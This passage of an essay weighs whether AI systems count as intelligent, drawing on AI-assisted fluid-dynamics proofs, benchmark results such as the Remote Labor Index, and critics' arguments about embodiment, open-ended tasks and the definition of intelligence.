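The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is a specific case of this worry. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, saw a possible way to break the equations using a part of them that others had often overlooked. Tristan Buckmaster took up their approach with Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's language models, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, blow up. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about this unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having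 seen it. In November, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had released a heavily AI-assisted proof that month that the Navier–Stokes equations blow up even without an outside force.

If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents got the method from people, but Buckmaster himself got it from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Even with the method, someone or something still had to produce a proof. Mathematicians learn nearly everything they know from other mathematicians, and nobody concludes from this that they lack intelligence of their own.

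An ability can be real wherever it came from, although the source does matter for some things, such as a signature. Even a perfect forgery is worthless, because a signature has to come from the person it names. But a child who learned everything about swimming from a teacher may still be able to swim, and you can find out by asking the teacher to let go. Ned Block's tape machine fails this kind of test because it can't answer anything its programmers hadn't anticipated.

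So the relevant evidence is success on problems whose answers weren't in the training data. The Navier–Stokes agents had no published proof to copy, and Sherburn keeps the TasteVal tasks secret so that models can't learn them. These systems can evidently do some things that no one had already done for them. Kirgis and colleagues were equally careful to keep the answers from their agents, but those agents failed.

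A critic could still correctly say that software would never have become intelligent if living people hadn't existed first. This is a point about history, and Singularitarians have no reason to deny it. I. J. Good assumed that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine.

The dependence on human records is also weaker in some subjects than in others. A model learning to program can try thousands of solutions and run them to find out which ones work, without seeing how a person would have done it. It can't do this in political science, where people provide not only the training data but also the only measure of a good research question, which is what political scientists think of it.

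### Power and repairs

AI systems also depend on people to keep them running. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* attributes the cost of the proof to the enormous amounts of electricity the chips needed. People generated that electricity, cooled the chips and replaced the ones that failed. If everyone at the data centre had left permanently, the agents would eventually have stopped.

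Unlike organisms, these AI systems do not maintain themselves, but this difference doesn't seem to explain how well they perform. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, while the systems did no maintenance on their own hardware. Self-maintenance therefore didn't cause the improvement, and it can't be necessary for the projects that the systems now complete.

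It could still be necessary for the rest. The best evidence for this suspicion comes from the experiment of Kirgis and colleagues. The two agents could see how much money and time they had left, and in their own reviews they repeatedly judged that their papers weren't good enough. Yet both stopped with more than half of the money for their own thinking unspent. Kirgis and colleagues write that the agents did not seem to grasp what the limits meant. An animal that has to live on what it finds can't be so careless about its resources, and Chandaria and colleagues suggested that an agent with something at stake would be more persistent.

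A more mundane explanation is that developers had given these models too little practice at projects lasting several days. Sherburn's results slightly support this. Claude Opus 5.5 has no more at stake than Opus 4.8 had, yet it used a limited supply of computing power more efficiently than the human experts did. But it was working on a set problem, and nobody has yet tried to test the two explanations against each other.

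### Tasks that nobody can mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it a transformative technology, and they don't argue that intelligence needs a living body. But a critic like Jaeger could use their observation, because checkable tasks come from his small worlds, where everything is defined in advance.

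Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a similar pattern. It examined several measures of progress, and the three that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics. But scores have also risen fast on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, and METR found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. Performance can improve on both kinds of task while the gap between them widens, so these findings don't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, but they make it unlikely that software can't do open-ended work at all.

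The gap also has an explanation that doesn't involve organisms. Computers can grade millions of attempts at problems in programming and mathematics, which makes these subjects ideal for reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI points out. Nobody can grade research agendas on that scale. If this explanation is correct, a reliable way to grade open-ended work should narrow the gap, even in software without a metabolism. If Jaeger is right, better grading will help only a little.

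Kirgis and colleagues found an early hint that AI systems can recognise bad research. The AI reviewers that their agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the data were hand-picked. A system with this ability could in principle train another to avoid such research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

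### What a score can't decide

Tests like these can settle whether software can do the work for which people need intelligence. If an agent answers an open question and convinces the people who spent months on it, then software can do that work, regardless of one's view on the role of living cells. If agents keep failing for years despite good training and grading, the critics' explanation will look more plausible than it does now.

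A benchmark score cannot determine whether a system should be called artificial intelligence. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still rejects the term, and a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would be no reason to accept it, because Bender could accurately describe the system as software that automates freelance projects.

Bender also complains that the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop rested on the unsupported conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The results of 2026 don't confirm that conjecture. Engineers have described very precisely how to train a network, but the machines discovered a proof about fluids without anyone having described how to do so.

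Carrico can likewise keep reserving "intelligence" for living creatures. But most listeners who are told that a machine isn't intelligent will expect it to fail at things an intelligent person can do. A speaker who withholds the word only because the machine isn't alive hasn't given them a reason to expect that, and would need separate evidence about what the machine can't do.
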